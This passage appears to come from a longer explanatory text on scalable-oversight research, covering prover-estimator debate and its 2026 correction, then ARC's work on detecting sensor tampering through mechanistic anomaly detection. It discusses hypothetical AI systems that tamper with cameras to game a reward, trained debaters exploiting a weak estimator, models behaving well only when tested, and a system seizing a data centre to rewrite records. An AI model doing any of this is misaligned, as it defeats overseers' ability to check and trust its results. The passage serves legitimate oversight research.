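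An earlier remedy required debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people could check, which gives up the main advantage of debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, still split the argument but no longer asked the opponent to find the flaw. They published a corrected version with co-authors in July 2026, which the description below follows except where the first version is mentioned.

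### The prover and the estimator

One system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws an answer with that probability and pays the prover a small reward if the two answers match.
2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
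3. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims. The protocol draws one combination and works out whether the original claim would then hold.
4. If the prover said "too low", it receives the result (1 or 0) minus the estimator's earlier probability, multiplied by the size of that round's reward. If it said "too high", the sign is reversed.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from the estimator's probability for it. After d rounds of splitting, a person judges the claim that is left, and this verdict takes the place of the drawn result.

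The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The rewards grow by a fixed factor each round, so the person's verdict counts most.

For example, suppose a claim holds only if four subclaims all hold, the debate splits it once, and the rewards grow by a factor of 4, from 1/16 to 1/4 to 1. Suppose also that one subclaim is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives the whole claim a probability of 0 and treats each subclaim as equally likely to be the only false one, so each gets a probability of 3/4. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover earns nothing from the first two rewards. If it then picks a subclaim and calls 3/4 too low, it gains 1/4 three times in four and loses 3/4 otherwise, so its average gain is zero.

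Now suppose all four subclaims are true and a dishonest estimator gives the same numbers. The prover misses the initial reward of 1/16. But whichever subclaim it picks, the person finds it true, and the prover gains 1/4.

### The prover as the test

Let y be 1 if the chosen subclaim is true and 0 otherwise, let p be the estimator's probability for it, and let a be 1, 0 or −1 for the prover's "too low", "about right" or "too high". The prover's average gain from the last round is

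E[ a (y − p) ].

This is the formula for a test's advantage, with the prover's choices as the weight. The estimator therefore needs only probabilities that are outcome indistinguishable from the truth about the subclaims for tests that run the prover a few times. In most earlier examples the checker was weaker than the predictor, but here the test is the stronger arguer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a variant of the usual correction algorithm, applied to the probabilities of all 2^q combinations of answers, to prove that such an estimator exists. Each correction makes the estimator use the prover one more time. As before, the number of corrections doesn't depend on how hard the questions are, so the estimator stays small even if locating the flaw would take exponential time.

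The resulting estimator has size

O( q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η² ),

where n is the length of the question and η is the extra payoff that a dishonest prover may still obtain. Each operation may be a run of the prover. The cost is comparable to the prover's only in the sense that, for fixed q, it is a polynomial multiple of it. In the example with four subclaims, setting η to a tenth of the initial reward gives about 400 million times n operations, ignoring constant factors. With 16 subclaims, the factor 2^(3q) alone is about 3 × 10¹⁴. These are upper bounds, and a trained model might do as well with far less.

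Nobody can run the correction algorithm, because every step uses the true answers to the subclaims. It is used to prove that a good estimator exists, which must then be found by training. The theorem applies only if the estimator can use the prover's abilities, as it could if both were copies of the same model. The weak party in this protocol is the person, who judges only one small claim.

### Completeness, soundness and the 2026 correction

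The protocol has to reward true answers as well as withhold rewards from false ones, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever the estimator's probability for every subclaim is within ε of the correct 0 or 1, the drawn result is wrong with probability at most ρε. The rewards then grow by a factor of ρ per round.

*Completeness.* Suppose that on all but a small fraction of questions, some available prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its splits are ρ-stable. On those questions, this prover can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in expectation, however powerful the estimator is.

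*Soundness.* For any prover, honest or not, some estimator of the size above keeps its average payoff below

Pr[the prover's answer is correct] / ρ^(d+1) + η.

In the example, 1/ρ^(d+1) is 1/16, or 0.0625. A prover that gives false answers to 30 percent of questions therefore averages at most about 0.044 plus η.

The completeness proof tracks the estimator's error through successive splits of the original claim into subclaims. If the estimator is wrong by e about the original claim, it can gain at most e/ρ^(d+1) from the initial reward. To stay consistent, it must be wrong by at least e/ρ about some subclaim. The honest prover has the correct answers and picks the subclaim with the largest error. After d splits the error is still at least e/ρ^d, and the estimator loses at least that much on the person's verdict, which is at least ρ times what it gained. An estimator that switches to honest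 probabilities partway down loses at least as much, because its probabilities become inconsistent between rounds.

Together, the theorems imply that honesty is a winning strategy if the prover commits to its strategy first and the estimator then adapts to it. If the conditions for completeness fail rarely enough, a prover that has nearly maximized its payoff against such an estimator answers less than a fraction 5ε of questions incorrectly, where ε now measures how close training comes to the optimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times per prover update. The result concerns averages, so the payoff from a single debate doesn't show whether that answer was right.

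The first version of the paper used conditional probabilities. The estimator took the subclaims in order and gave each one a probability that depended on the answers drawn so far, and the debate continued from that probability. The correction instead uses marginal probabilities, meaning each subclaim's overall chance of being true.

Suppose a claim has two subclaims, exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which. If the protocol draws "true" for the first, a consistent estimator must give the second a conditional probability of 0. But the draw was random, so the second subclaim is still true half the time. A dishonest prover can pick it, call the probability too low and gain 1/2 on average. The estimator could treat the subclaims as independent, but then both would come out true a quarter of the time, which contradicts its probability of 0 for the whole claim. With marginal probabilities,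 it can give each subclaim 1/2, which is consistent with exactly one being false.

The repair makes stability harder to achieve. The first version assumed that errors could halve from one level of the argument to the next, as they might if a majority vote averaged out independent mistakes. But an estimator that only has to keep its marginal probabilities within ε can make all its mistakes at once, with probability ε. Voting cannot correct simultaneous mistakes, so ρ is at least 1 for any argument whose result depends on its subclaims.

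### True arguments that the protocol rejects

If a claim needs all of its q subclaims, ρ equals q. The guaranteed payoff is then 1/q^(d+1), which is no better than the chance of finding a single flaw by checking one final claim at random. The protocol improves on random checks only if ρ is smaller than q.

If a majority vote combines the subclaims and at least three-quarters of them support the right answer, the estimator can reverse the result only by getting at least a quarter of them wrong. Its average share of wrong answers is at most ε, so this happens with probability at most 4ε, and ρ = 4 is enough for any number of subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the smallest possible ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, an established measure of how easily a function's value changes when groups of its inputs flip.

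The protocol barely rewards a long, correct proof in which every step is necessary. Suppose the rewards are set for ρ = 4 and the prover splits a true theorem into 100 necessary steps. The estimator can declare the theorem false and claim that exactly one step fails, with a 1 percent chance for each step. The prover can tell that every step is correct, but it gains only 0.01 from the person's verdict, compared with the 0.0625 it would earn with an honest estimator. The protocol also fails to reward a prover that can give the right answer but can't resolve the subclaims that would justify it.

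Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as a loss of usefulness but not of safety, because soundness does not require stability. That defence is weaker if people make arguments stable by adding evidence. The first version proposed replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence. If 11 pieces are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time when the pieces are independent, but may be wrong 10 percent of the time when they all rely on one source. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol cannot check independence, and the forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines the resulting problem.

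Training may not find the strategies that the theorems describe. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to play the prover and the estimator. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information about the answers. This is consistent with the soundness theorem, which compares the prover with a nearly best estimator, but it means that a high payoff for the prover is evidence of honest answers only if the estimator is good enough.

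### Two mechanisms behind one observation

Every debate ends with a human judgement, which may rest on a camera image or another measurement. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that Christiano heads, studies cases where a system can produce the right measurement in the wrong way. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a hypothetical diamond in a vault and a model that predicts very accurately what the vault's cameras will show. The cameras may show the diamond because it is there or because someone has tampered with them.

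Suppose the model correctly predicts a 0.95 probability that the cameras will show the diamond if guards stay in the room, and a 0.99 probability if someone feeds the cameras a recording. A program that searches for the plan with the highest probability will choose the recording.

No test on outcomes can reject the model, whatever the test's computing power, because the recorded outcome y is what the cameras show and the model's probability for it equals the true one. E[w(x)(y − p(x))] is therefore zero for every weight w. A useful test would need to use whether the diamond is really there as its outcome. If nobody can observe that directly, someone needs a procedure that separates genuine cases from tampering.

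ARC hoped to detect tampering from the model's internal calculations. Camera images normally fit together because they show a real room, but after tampering they fit together because someone designed them to. If the model's internal calculations differ in the two cases, a program could learn how the usual predictions arise and flag a prediction that arises in another way. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022) examines whether an efficient program can always do this when the mechanisms are clearly different.

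Its main example is an old test for prime numbers, based on a theorem of Fermat. The test picks a random number a below n, computes the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail. With n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 8, so 15 fails. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every a because 2, 10 and 16, the numbers one below its prime factors, all divide 560. Composite numbers that pass for every a are called Carmichael numbers.

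Primes and Carmichael numbers thus pass Fermat's test for different reasons. Suppose people knew only this test and asked an AI to find a large number that passes it and has some further property. If the property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the AI may return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for plans that lead to good camera images may return one that tampers with the camera.

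Better tests than Fermat's can distinguish primes from composites such as 561. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves remainder 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 is not prime. ARC worries that training might discover something like Fermat's test without an automatic way to find a better one.

### How common such cases might be

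ARC knew of no function with two clearly different mechanisms that no known efficient procedure can tell apart. It would also be odd for a hidden structure to affect a model's output while leaving no detectable trace. Primality may be a misleading example because it has little internal structure, whereas a model that predicts people's behaviour in detail presumably represents a good deal about them. Its representation of what a person is would be weak if it could not distinguish real people from a faked image of them.

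One reason to doubt the claim is that it covers every possible circuit, so it would have consequences throughout mathematics, and few claims of that kind are true. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence, because nobody has defined "different mechanisms" precisely enough to say what would count as one. Some calculations also show that a structure exists without finding it, as when a primality test shows that a number has factors without identifying them. And mathematicians used Fermat's test for centuries before finding fast tests that Carmichael numbers fail, so an automatic method for deriving such tests from Fermat's would be remarkable. ARC estimated a chance of about 20 percent that some precise version of the claim is true and sufficient to rule out tampering.

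If the claim is false, many other safety methods fail too. Rewarding a model for honest answers about tampering doesn't help if no efficient program can recognise tampering, because training then has no such program to find. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, has the same limit. In a debate, the estimator could at best estimate that 1 percent of plans like this one involve tampering, without identifying which ones.

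ARC considered several alternatives. Engineers could make sensors so hard to deceive that doing the task is easier than deceiving them, although a system that took control of the data centre could rewrite every record. They could also make accidental tampering practically impossible, then argue that a system which tampers on purpose must be able to recognise what it is doing, but ARC had no proof that it must. Or they could define what it means for a model to know what is going on, and check that it does.

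### ARC's position in 2026

ARC has neither proved its conjecture nor found a counterexample. In June 2026 Michael Winer, an ARC researcher speaking for himself, described detecting unusual mechanisms as optional and "mostly on the back burner". He added that nobody had yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

Most of the work now concerns an earlier step, predicting a model's behaviour from its internal structure without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Winer illustrates the difference with the numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers do. Ordinary sampling would estimate the share across the whole range at 52 percent. An estimator of ARC's kind starts at 50 percent, because there is no prior reason to expect a bias, and applies the 1,000 answers only to those 1,000 numbers, which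 moves the estimate by about two millionths of a percentage point. This caution matters because a model might behave well only when it is being tested.

ARC's work builds on the heuristic estimators described earlier. ARC has a method that estimates the average output of simple neural networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that the estimator must account for. Cryptographic results also limit what any bounded inspection of a finished model can rule out, so ARC plans to record the structure as training creates it.

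Christiano set out the programme's two main assumptions in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, to which he gives less than even odds. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he doesn't give any other current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence either.

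Christiano still expects explanations to help with the vault problem. If people knew why the cameras usually show the diamond, they could reward a system for that cause instead of for the image. ARC has done little recent work on this because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.
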